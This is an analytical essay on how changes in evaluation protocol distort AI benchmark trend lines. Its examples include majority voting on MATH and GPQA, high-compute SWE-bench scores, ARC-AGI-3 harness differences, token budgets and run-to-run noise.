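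Lei and colleagues tested only a random third of MATH, but that third has more than 1,600 problems, so the standard error is at most 0.8 points. Luck in the choice of problems is therefore unlikely to explain the 3.6-point lead over the earlier record.

The same pattern appears on Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH. Lei and colleagues raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a sample of them from 54.7% to 76.7%. When GPT-4o was released a month later, it ranked first of 56 models on Epoch AI's overall capability index, but it scores 51% on Level 5 according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)*. The best model now scores 98%.

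No model beat the August 2023 record with a single answer per problem and no code until September 2024. On 12 September, OpenAI reported 85.5% for o1-preview and 94.8% for o1. Days later, the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) reported 85.9% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B with greedy decoding.

The protocol also changes within the single-answer column. The last row partly reflects o1's larger reasoning budget, and *HARP* (2024) notes that OpenAI used a 500-question subset of MATH. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 1 point, much less than o1's 10.8-point lead over Qwen2-Math.

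GPT-4o's score is less certain. The o1 announcement lists it at 60.3% with one answer, not 76.6%, and Alibaba measured 81.1% for the version released in August 2024. If 60.3% were correct for May, GPT-4 Turbo's 72.6% would be the best single-answer score in that row, but the comparison between March and summer would stay the same.

Subtracting a fixed amount from the heavy-protocol scores would not correct the trend, because the gain from a heavy protocol varies between models. Code and selection together added 23.5 points to GPT-4's score in 2023. A year later, code and best-of-8 selection with a reward model added only 7.0 points to Qwen2.5-Math-72B's score, raising it from 85.9% to 92.9%. The selection methods differ, but the newer model also had far fewer failures left to correct.

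### A doubtful case on GPQA

Majority voting can also hide progress when it is used for both the old and the new model. If the old model answers each question correctly 60% of the time and the new one 90%, single-answer scores rise by 30 points, but both models score about 100% when the vote includes enough answers per question.

OpenAI's results on GPQA Diamond seem to show a change of protocol hiding progress, but one of the scores, o1-preview's 78.3% with 64 votes, does not fit OpenAI's own scores by subject. From o1-preview to o1, the single-answer score rose from 73.3% to 77.3%, while the score with 64 votes fell from 78.3% to 78.0%. Voting raised o1-preview's score by 7.8 points in biology, 0.3 in chemistry and 0.1 in physics, so an overall gain of 5.0 points would require biology to make up at least 60% of the questions. GPT-4o scored 61.6% in biology and at least 40.2% in the other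 subjects, so with that share of biology its overall score would be at least 53%, but OpenAI reports 50.6%.

The single-answer scores fit a subject mix of about 10% biology, 47% chemistry and 43% physics. With that mix, o1-preview's voted score would be about 74%, and o1 would have gained about 4 points under either protocol. The 78.3% figure is probably a mistake, so any estimate that uses it to work out how much of the rise came from the model and how much from voting is unreliable.

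### When a laboratory drops its high-compute score

A record can also stay unchanged because the lab that set it stops reporting results under the same protocol. This happened with Anthropic's scores on SWE-bench Verified. For several releases, Anthropic published a main score and a "high compute" score, for which a scoring model chose among parallel attempts.

| Release | Main score | High-compute score | Best score so far |
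|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 63.7% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 80.9% | none | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 80.8% | none | 82.0% |

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* gives both scores for that model. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports an average of five independent trials on SWE-bench Verified, with no selection among attempts. Between these two releases, the main score rose by 3.7 points, but the best score so far did not change. Between May and November 2025, the main score rose by 8.2 points and the best score by only 1.8.

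Opus 4.5 would have needed to gain only 1.2 points from parallel sampling to beat 82.0%. For the three Sonnet models in the table, the high-compute procedure removed 18% to 27% of the failures left by the main protocol. A reduction of that size would put Opus 4.5 at roughly 84% to 86%. This estimate is rough because the tasks it still fails may be harder to solve by sampling, and some may have faulty tests.

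ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* called 80.9% the new state of the art for code generation. That is reasonable if only main scores are compared, but Anthropic had already published a higher score two months earlier.

Anthropic also left out the high-compute result when it wrote that Opus 4.5 at medium effort "matches Sonnet 4.5’s best score" on SWE-bench Verified. That score cannot be Sonnet 4.5's high-compute 82.0%, because Opus 4.5 reached only 80.9% at its default high effort. Anthropic puts Opus 4.5's lead at the highest effort level at 4.3 points, slightly more than the 3.7 between the main scores. Adding 4.3 to Sonnet 4.5's main score of 77.2% gives 81.5%, still below 82.0%.

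The main scores are not fully comparable either. Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% with an extra prompt encouraging heavy tool use, which Anthropic left out of Opus 4.6's main test. Sonnet 4.5 also scored 78.2% with a one-million-token context window, but Anthropic chose the lower score as its primary result because the longer setup had been involved in recent technical problems. With the extra prompt, Opus 4.6 scored 81.4%, which is 4.2 points above Sonnet 4.5's main score, although the reasoning settings differed. This is still below the 82.0% record.

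*Gemini 2.5* (2025) makes this mistake easier to avoid by listing single-attempt and multiple-attempt results on SWE-bench Verified in separate rows. Single-attempt scores rise from 22.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 59.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google could continue that row unchanged even if it stopped running multiple attempts.

### When the budget is too small to show the gain

Keeping the protocol fixed can hide progress too. In this invented example, an evaluator tests an old and a new model with two token budgets:

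| | 100,000 tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 40% |
| New model | 38% | 70% |
| Change | −2 points | +30 points |

A series that always uses 100,000 tokens shows a small decline from the old model to the new one, while a series that always uses 10 million shows a large gain. Neither series changes protocol. The old model has stopped improving by 100,000 tokens, perhaps because it loses track of longer work. The new model may use its first 100,000 tokens to explore the task, so it misses a few easy points early but scores higher later.

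If the new model's score rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget, it gains 16 points for each tenfold increase. The new model would pass the old one at about 133,000 tokens and reach 54% at 1 million. An evaluator who had set the limit a third higher would have seen no decline, but would still have missed almost all of the gain.

The evaluator might also switch from the small budget to the large one when the new model comes out. The series would then rise from 40% to 70%, and the new model's share of that rise would be from −2 to +30 points, depending on which change is counted first. Readers would be right to be suspicious of the larger budget, but subtracting its whole effect under the new model would also remove the real gain.

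Real cases are probably milder. If a new model leads slightly at a small budget and by much more at a large one, a test at the small budget still shows improvement but understates it. The AI Security Institute's tests suggest that this happens, since newer models gained more from extra tokens on some benchmarks.

Lei and colleagues found a similar difference between methods for using one model. They took 200 MATH problems that GPT-4 Turbo had answered incorrectly and let each method generate increasing numbers of responses. Plain prompting, written-out reasoning and voting corrected some errors with few queries, but leveled off at about 20% of the problems. The three-role system corrected nearly 90% when it could make many queries. A test with a low limit on queries would have missed most of that advantage.

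The 90% does not estimate the gain on the whole benchmark, because the sample excluded problems GPT-4 Turbo had already solved, and the longer procedure might get some of those wrong. The main test stopped after five rounds of proposing facts and showed a net gain of 15.1 points, equal to 56% of the original failures.

Some progress makes models more efficient without raising their scores. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens. A series that recorded only these scores would show no progress from Sonnet 4.5 to the newer Opus 4.5. The gain would appear in a series that tracked the number of tokens needed to reach a fixed score.

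### Is a fixed budget the fair comparison?

One objection is that newer models should not get credit for using more tokens. If a model needs 100 times as many tokens to show its advantage, a buyer limited to the old token budget gains nothing from it. A fixed budget also prevents a laboratory from raising its score by using more computation.

This is a good argument for a series that measures what a given budget buys. In the invented example, someone limited to 100,000 tokens per task has no reason to switch from the old model. But the small-budget series does not measure what the best available system can do. The best available score rose from 40% to 70%, because the old model never scores above 40% at any budget in the example. Someone who wants to know whether any AI system can now carry out a difficult cyberattack, for instance, needs the best available score, since an attacker may be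 willing to pay for the longer run.

The objection also needs a definition of "fixed", because the same number of tokens can cost different amounts on different models. Sonnet 4.5 cost $15 per million output tokens at launch and Opus 4.5 cost $25. At its highest effort level, Opus 4.5 used 48% fewer output tokens than Sonnet 4.5, but its output cost only 13% less. At medium effort, it used 76% fewer output tokens and its output cost 60% less. These figures leave out input tokens, which can make up much of the cost of an agent run.

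Prices also change over time. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) describes the model as matching GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code at half the price. An evaluator with a fixed dollar budget could therefore give GPT-4o about twice as many tokens, whereas under a fixed token budget both models would get the same number and the lower price would not affect the score.

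## Should a series use one standard setup or the setup that suits each model?

An evaluator who tests agents has to decide whether to give every model the same harness or give each model the one its developer recommends. This choice can greatly affect the results. ARC Prize has tested several models both ways on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark it launched in March 2026, and the year's progress looks different in the two sets of scores.

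The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of 135 small puzzle games, which a model sees as grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by playing. ARC Prize's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), divides the games into 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number taken by people who were also seeing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, it earns (h/a)², up to a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. It earns nothing for a level it does not finish, and later levels count for more. A total score of 63% could mean that the model failed more than a third of the levels, or that it finished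 all of them with 26% more actions than the baseline.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC Prize's *Standard harness* gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The *Provider Adapter* uses the model developer's memory features to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and to summarise long histories (OpenAI calls this summarising "compaction").

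ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives scores and costs on the semi-private games. The costs below are rounded to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
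| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Going from medium to max effort adds 24.1 points under the Standard harness and 0.2 under the adapter. The adapter scores had almost no room to rise, but they also barely fell at lower effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapter run still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. A likely explanation is that a model that loses its reasoning after each action has to work out the game again before the next action, so it benefits more from extra thinking at each step.

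The effect of the harness also depends on the effort level. The adapter adds 35.9 points at max effort and 59.8 at medium. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences within the adapter column may be due to chance.

The Standard runs were also more expensive, and they cost most at medium effort, because the model took more actions to get through the games. TNW reports that on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, but all eight runs in the table cost more. Strictly enforcing the cap would have cut off the Standard runs earliest and probably widened the gap.

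### Which jumps remain on the standard setup?

ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September in the same ARC-AGI-3 column. The first score comes from the Standard harness and the second from the adapter, so a series copied from that column contains a protocol break. TNW compared the two scores directly in its launch coverage, and later corrected this by comparing 7.8% with 62.7%.

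The Standard scores of the autumn models appear in a news report by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The table below compares both lines, using semi-private games only.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | none |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | none |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | none |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | none |
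| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz's "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" (November 2026) gives Fable 5.2's Standard score as 79% rather than 81.2%. ARC Prize's results column lists 97.7% for the model, which is presumably its score with the adapter, since both reports put the Standard score far lower.

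The September jump is real but much smaller than it looks in the mixed column. Scores rise by 69.7 points from Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra in that column, but by only 32.5 points on the Standard harness. Opus 5's 22.4-point gain over GPT-5.6 Sol involves no change to the adapter. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort, for lack of time (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% at its own "high" setting, which would reduce its lead over Opus 5 to 24.6 points, although "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning at both companies.

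The Standard line also has breaks. In April, ARC Prize changed the human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player and raised the cap on level scores. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* puts the combined effect at about half a point. That is as much as the best model's entire score at launch, but small compared with the later jumps.

The prompt changed in June. The original version mentioned that the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn, but did not say that the model could use the reply for notes. The GPT and Gemini models usually replied with only an action, such as "ACTION1", and so kept no notes. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) announced a prompt that explains that the reply can be used this way. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models, because it estimated the cost at $40,000.

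The prompt change affects the first part of the series most. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, from before the change. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% after it, and some of that rise may come from the new prompt. The much larger jumps from July to November all came after the change.

### Why public and semi-private scores do not mix

OpenAI objected to the official Standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness, and 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. With those changes, the model also used about a sixth as many output tokens.

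The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages, so the model lost its record of early moves. OpenAI's version instead summarised the history, with a limit of 175,000 tokens. OpenAI says the two limits are similar in length because the grids that make up most of the text take about one token per character.

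The 25-point gain measures the effect of the protocol alone, since the model and the games stayed the same. It cannot be placed in the semi-private series because it was measured on public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but those scores come from different sets of games, public and semi-private, and different harnesses. Comparing 38.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private 7.8% is also wrong, because it mixes the two sets of games and makes the two settings appear to multiply the score by nearly five instead of about three.

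No fixed correction converts public-set scores to semi-private ones. The launch paper describes the public games as materially easier, which is consistent with early scores such as Opus 4.8's 4.9% on the public set and 1.5% on the semi-private set. But ARC Prize's current policy states that the public set is harder and that semi-private scores should be higher. The policy counts differences of up to 15 points as good agreement.

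A more basic weakness of public scores is that developers can study the games. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that ARC Prize publishes only aggregate scores for the semi-private set, so outsiders cannot check it game by game for similar problems.

Purpose-built harnesses scored 99% or higher on the public set well before GPT-6. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most scores are self-reported, lists baseline1 at 99.0% on 15 July and Retrodict at 99.9% on 19 July. Baseline1 is a coding agent that writes a program simulating each game and plans with it. Retrodict records every frame and tests its theories of the rules against that record. Tycho reached 100% on 29 July. In May, ARC Prize had adapted OpenClaw, a harness with memory and code execution, and scored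 only 5.2%. Memory alone was evidently not enough, though differences between the underlying models may also explain part of the gap.

Another of these harnesses, Schema, reportedly scored 99% on the public set by keeping the better of two runs, which makes its score resemble pass@2. If a harness earned full marks on each game 90% of the time and nothing otherwise, it would average 90% over single runs and 99% with this rule. A best-of-two score therefore does not belong in the same series as ARC Prize's single runs, even when both use the same games. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, also groups Schema with specialised harnesses that reach similar scores but use several times as many tokens as a method that searches a log of past moves.

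### When did models saturate the benchmark?

If saturation means a first score of at least 95%, the answer depends on which line the evaluator follows:

| Line | First score of 95% or more |
|---|---|
| Public games, purpose-built harness from outside ARC Prize | 15 July 2026 |
| Semi-private games, Provider Adapter | 2 September 2026 |
| Semi-private games, Standard harness | not reached by early December 2026 |

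The first line leaves out the Human Intelligence Harness, which ARC Prize built and lists at 95.3% on 14 April, because its designers put as much human insight into it as they could. The first two dates in the table are seven weeks apart. Three months after the second line reached its ceiling, the third was still at about 80%. The result was different again in the competition on the fully private games, where the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed, according to Faisal.

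OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester would also fall short of full marks, scoring 48% on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35 points below this average with the official harness and about 10 points below it with OpenAI's settings, so the harness affects how close the model appears to human performance.

### The case for a common setup

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model handles problems that nobody prepared it for. A harness can contain a lot of human insight about a benchmark, so a series that allowed such harnesses would partly measure their builders' skill.

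Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the rest of the public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The model could evidently read the grids and send valid actions, since it did both well on the first game, but the harness's strategy did not transfer to the second.

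This is strong evidence against harnesses built for the benchmark, but not against the Provider Adapter, which contains general memory features and no strategy for the games. The adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's score to 99.9% on games that developers cannot study.

The common setup also has the practical advantage of still separating the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points on the Standard harness but by only 2.5 with the adapter. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the Standard score rose by 7.6 points, while the adapter score had no room to rise. A series that switched to the adapter in September would have stopped showing progress almost immediately.

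ARC Prize can also keep its own harness stable. A developer can change how its service summarises long histories at any time, so an adapter line could contain breaks that the evaluator cannot detect.

A common harness does not fully isolate the model, though. The launch paper says that a commercial model may use its own tools behind the interface, where ARC Prize cannot see them. It also predicts that the best ideas from outside harnesses will move into the models, as happened with written-out reasoning, which researchers first applied from outside and which later became part of OpenAI's o1.

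A common setup also doesn't show why a model improved. A company could raise a model's Standard score by training it on many similar games, without making it much better at anything else. When Opus 5 jumped to 30.2%, The Decoder named targeted training data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes and reported that independent tests suggested narrower gains.

### The case for each model's own setup

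OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning in the conversation, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex run them that way. On this view, the Standard harness, which removes that reasoning, tests the model under conditions its users rarely encounter. The lower score then reflects the missing reasoning as well as the model's ability.

The comparison with people strengthens this objection. ARC Prize aims to give human and AI test-takers the same procedure, so that neither has extra information. But a person who works out on the third move that two blocks mirror each other still remembers it on the fourth, while a model under the Standard harness retains the idea only if it wrote it down.

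The same interface can also affect models unequally. Under the original prompt, a model that tended to explain itself in its replies could refer back to those explanations on later turns, while one that replied with only an action had almost nothing to refer back to. The Decoder describes a similar dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it had, some of Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol came from the difference in interfaces.

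François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. He ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he finds this acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost.

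Chollet's distinction is sound, and the Provider Adapter falls on the permitted side. But a company can still try several permitted settings and publish the best result. OpenAI's draft announcement of GPT-6 gave the score as 98.6%, which matches the adapter result at max effort. The live version gave 99.99%, according to TNW, although ARC Prize's highest figure is 99.95%. The difference is small only because the scores were close to 100%.

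The adapter score is the better guide to whether GPT-6 Astra can learn these games, since the adapter uses ordinary features of OpenAI's service and costs less to run. The Standard score measures the narrower ability to learn a game when the model's only memory is what it writes for itself. Part of the rise in Standard scores may come from better notes. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned the games into logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking their state, which would be especially useful to a model that loses everything else.

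### Reporting both

ARC Prize now reports the two results separately because, it says, the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". No single correction could convert one set of results into the other, because the adapter adds 47.7 points for Gemini 4 Argon, 29.7 for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 16.5 for Claude Fable 5.2. The models' ranking also changes with the harness. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by roughly 9 to 11 points on the Standard harness and trails it by 2.3 with the adapter.

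Two scores still don't show the effect of reasoning effort, which made a 24-point difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on one of the harnesses. A full grid of harnesses and effort levels would show it, but the eight runs in ARC Prize's table cost a total of about $226,000. Running both harnesses only at max effort cost about $43,000. For a small non-profit, testing one effort level under each harness is a more realistic standard, provided that the level is included in the label.

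The adapter line also starts only in September, so it is easy to join the start of the standard line to the end of the adapter line. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% without the adapter, and GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% with it at max effort. Of that 90.8-point rise, 54.9 points come from changing the model first and 35.9 from then adding the adapter. The split can't be calculated in the other order because ARC Prize's results include no adapter score for GPT-5.6 Sol on these games. In that order, the model would account for less than half of the rise only if GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 53.2% with the adapter. Its 38.3% on the public games makes that unlikely, but one run of GPT-5.6 Sol with the adapter on the semi-private games would have settled the question.

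## Can a protocol break be detected from published scores alone?

When nobody has tested both models under both protocols, an analyst can still try to estimate the effect of the protocol from published scores and their dates. The standard method is a regression that fits a straight line and lets it jump and change slope at the date t₀ when the protocol changed:

y = a + bt + cP + dP(t − t₀) + e

Here y is a model's score, t is its release date, and P is 0 under the old protocol and 1 under the new one. The coefficient b is the yearly gain under the old protocol, c is the jump, d is the change in slope, and e is noise. With enough scores on both sides of t₀, the regression estimates c and d well. But c and d measure the effect of the protocol only if scores would otherwise have kept rising along the old line.

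### Why more scores do not help

That assumption fails if a new kind of model arrives together with the new protocol. Let N be 0 for the older kind of model and 1 for the newer kind, which brings its own jump m and its own change of slope g:

y = a + bt + cP + mN + dP(t − t₀) + gN(t − t₀) + e

If developers test every model of the new kind under the new protocol and every older model under the old one, N equals P for every score. The equation then reduces to

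y = a + bt + (c + m)P + (d + g)P(t − t₀) + e

The scores determine only the sums c + m and d + g. If the jump is 10 points, a protocol effect of 10 and a model effect of 0 fit the scores exactly as well as 0 and 10, or 25 and −15. More scores of the same kind would make the estimate of the jump more precise but would not show how to divide it between the two effects. Statistical software often drops one of two identical terms and continues, which can make the remaining term appear to explain everything.

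### What one bridge model adds

Separating the two effects requires at least one bridge model, meaning a model scored under both protocols with nothing else changed. OpenAI's AIME 2024 scores for GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 can be used to check how well a single bridge works. The table omits two of the six scores so that o1-preview is the only bridge.

| Model | One answer | 64 votes |
|---|---|---|
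| GPT-4o | 9.3% | hidden |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | hidden | 83.3% |

Because o1-preview was scored both with one answer and with voting, the 74.0-point rise from 9.3% to 83.3% can be split into three parts. The change from GPT-4o to o1-preview, both with one answer, accounts for 35.3 points, adding voting to o1-preview accounts for 12.1, and the change from o1-preview to o1, both with voting, accounts for 26.6.

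Voting adds 12.1 points at o1-preview's level of ability. If it helped every model equally, GPT-4o would score 21.4% with 64 votes and o1 would score 71.2% with one answer. The hidden scores are 13.4% and 74.4%, so these estimates are 8.0 points too high for GPT-4o and 3.2 points too low for o1. When the effect varies this much, an analyst needs several bridge models, from the weakest in the series to the strongest.

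### Noise from run to run

Even a bridge model gives a poor estimate if its scores are noisy. On a 30-question AIME set, one question is worth 3.3 points. If the answers are independent, a score of p from one run has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/30), which is 9.1 points at 50%. The difference between two such runs has a standard error of 12.9 points, which is larger than the gain from voting in o1-preview's score.

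These are upper limits for repeated runs on the same questions, because they assume the model has an even chance of solving each one. A model that always solves 15 of the questions and never solves the other 15 would score 50% on every run.

Noise at the upper limit would hide most protocol breaks in a short series. Suppose a series has ten evenly spaced scores, each from one run, and the protocol changes after the fifth. The estimated jump would have a standard error of 11.7 points, so the jump would have to be about 23 points to be two standard errors from zero. Averaging 64 runs per score would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points. A 5-point jump would then be visible, but its cause would still be unknown.

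Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this noise in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, using nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They ran each model with 20 random seeds, on the same hardware and software, on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and the 40 questions of AMC 2023, another school competition. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, since the standard deviation for 30 independent answers cannot exceed 9.1 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

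Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 moved scores by up to 15 points. AIME scores varied across five computing clusters by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another, but chance could explain much of that. If each score was an average of ten runs, its standard error could be as high as 2.9 points. With an error that large, the highest and lowest of five scores would differ by 6.7 points on average even if the clusters had no effect.

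This noise can look like progress. Several research teams trained DeepSeek's smallest R1 model further and reported higher AIME scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested these models under one protocol, the gains fell within the original model's variation between runs. The teams that reported their settings had used the same temperature and length limit, but they used different evaluation software and averaged their scores over anywhere from 5 to 64 runs.

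Single runs also put models in the wrong order. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 models 80 times on each of four 30-question mathematics sets, then compared rankings from one run with the ranking by average score over all 80. The best ranking methods reached a Kendall correlation of 0.78 to 0.86, depending on the set. If we ignore ties, that means single runs put roughly 7% to 11% of model pairs in the wrong order.

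### Settings that shift every run

Averaging runs does not remove the effect of a setting that raises or lowers every run's score. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) separated such effects from noise by averaging 64 samples per question and changing one setting at a time. The main tests used four DeepSeek R1 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Repeating a test with identical settings changed the scores by at most 1.4 points.

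| Setting changed | Benchmark | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the question set, which may omit descriptions of figures | AIME | up to 3.9 points |
| Instruction before or after the question | AIME | under 2 points |
| Model split across two processors instead of one | AIME and GPQA Diamond | under 2 points |
| Order of the options or position of the correct one | GPQA Diamond | mostly above 5 points |

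The models scored highest on GPQA when the correct answer was always option A, where some public evaluation code puts it by default. An evaluator who switched from that code to shuffled options could therefore lower the later scores in a series by several points, and a label such as "pass@1" would still be accurate.

Even the number of runs can mislead. Sun and colleagues also repeated tests 16 times with the same random seed. For the smallest model, 37 of 48 results never changed after the first run. For those 37, an "average of 16" contained no more information than a single run.

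Agent benchmark scores also depend on the computer the agent works on. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. At the strictest level, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory or processor allowance. The score was 6 points higher at the most generous level, which had no cap, than at the strictest (p < 0.01).

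Most of the score gain came after the allowance had already been tripled. Tripling it cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the change in score was within noise, because most of the runs that no longer hit an infrastructure failure would have failed anyway. Removing the cap entirely cut failures by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points. With more memory, an agent could install large software packages or run heavy tests that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models started by installing a standard set of Python tools and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory.

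On SWE-bench, increasing memory fivefold raised the score by only 1.54 points, measured on 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the evaluators have documented and matched the resources. Its own 0.7-point lead over GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench, with each model in its preferred harness, is well below that threshold.

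### Do developers' GPQA scores match independent runs?

Epoch AI found that published scores on GPQA Diamond were mostly reliable when it compared them with its own runs of one leading model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
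| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. These results are good evidence against large exaggerations, such as adding 10 points through an undisclosed protocol.

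The test was much worse at detecting small differences. To be flagged, a difference had to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 3.9 to 6.3 points depending on the model. If a developer had inflated a score by 4 points and the standard error was 2.7, the test would have detected it only about a third of the time. Voting added only 0.7 points to o1's GPQA score, so the test would probably miss the use of voting with a strong reasoning model.

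Pooling the results gives a tighter limit. The average difference is +1.1 points across the seven models other than Mistral, whose published score came from an outside evaluator. The standard error is about 1.0 if the errors are independent, so a general overstatement of more than about 3 points is unlikely, but the data are consistent with 1 or 2.

The standard errors are also larger than necessary for this comparison. They are about the size expected from drawing 198 questions at random, but the developers and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so a test based only on variation between runs could detect smaller differences.

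Choosing one model per developer left out a known mismatch between a developer's score and Epoch AI's. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones. Epoch AI's own settings can also lower scores. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often gave its answer in the wrong format.

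The entry for Opus 4.1 lists a published score of 74.9%, the same score Anthropic gave for the earlier Opus 4 without extended thinking. Epoch AI may have compared two settings without reasoning, or listed the older model's score by mistake.

Agreement between two evaluators at one date does not show that the protocol stayed the same over time. If a developer and Epoch AI both let a new model reason for longer than its predecessors, their scores will match, but both series will contain the same protocol break.

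### Did the composite index speed up because protocols changed?

The same problem affects a widely cited finding about the pace of AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

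The fitted line for reasoning models was also higher than the line for non-reasoning models, by 4.7 points in September 2024 and 8.3 points in February 2025. Epoch AI classes every model after GPT-4.5, released that February, as a reasoning model, so the non-reasoning line ends there. The reasoning group combines new training methods, longer reasoning and higher test budgets. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) acknowledges that several such changes happened within a few months of each other.

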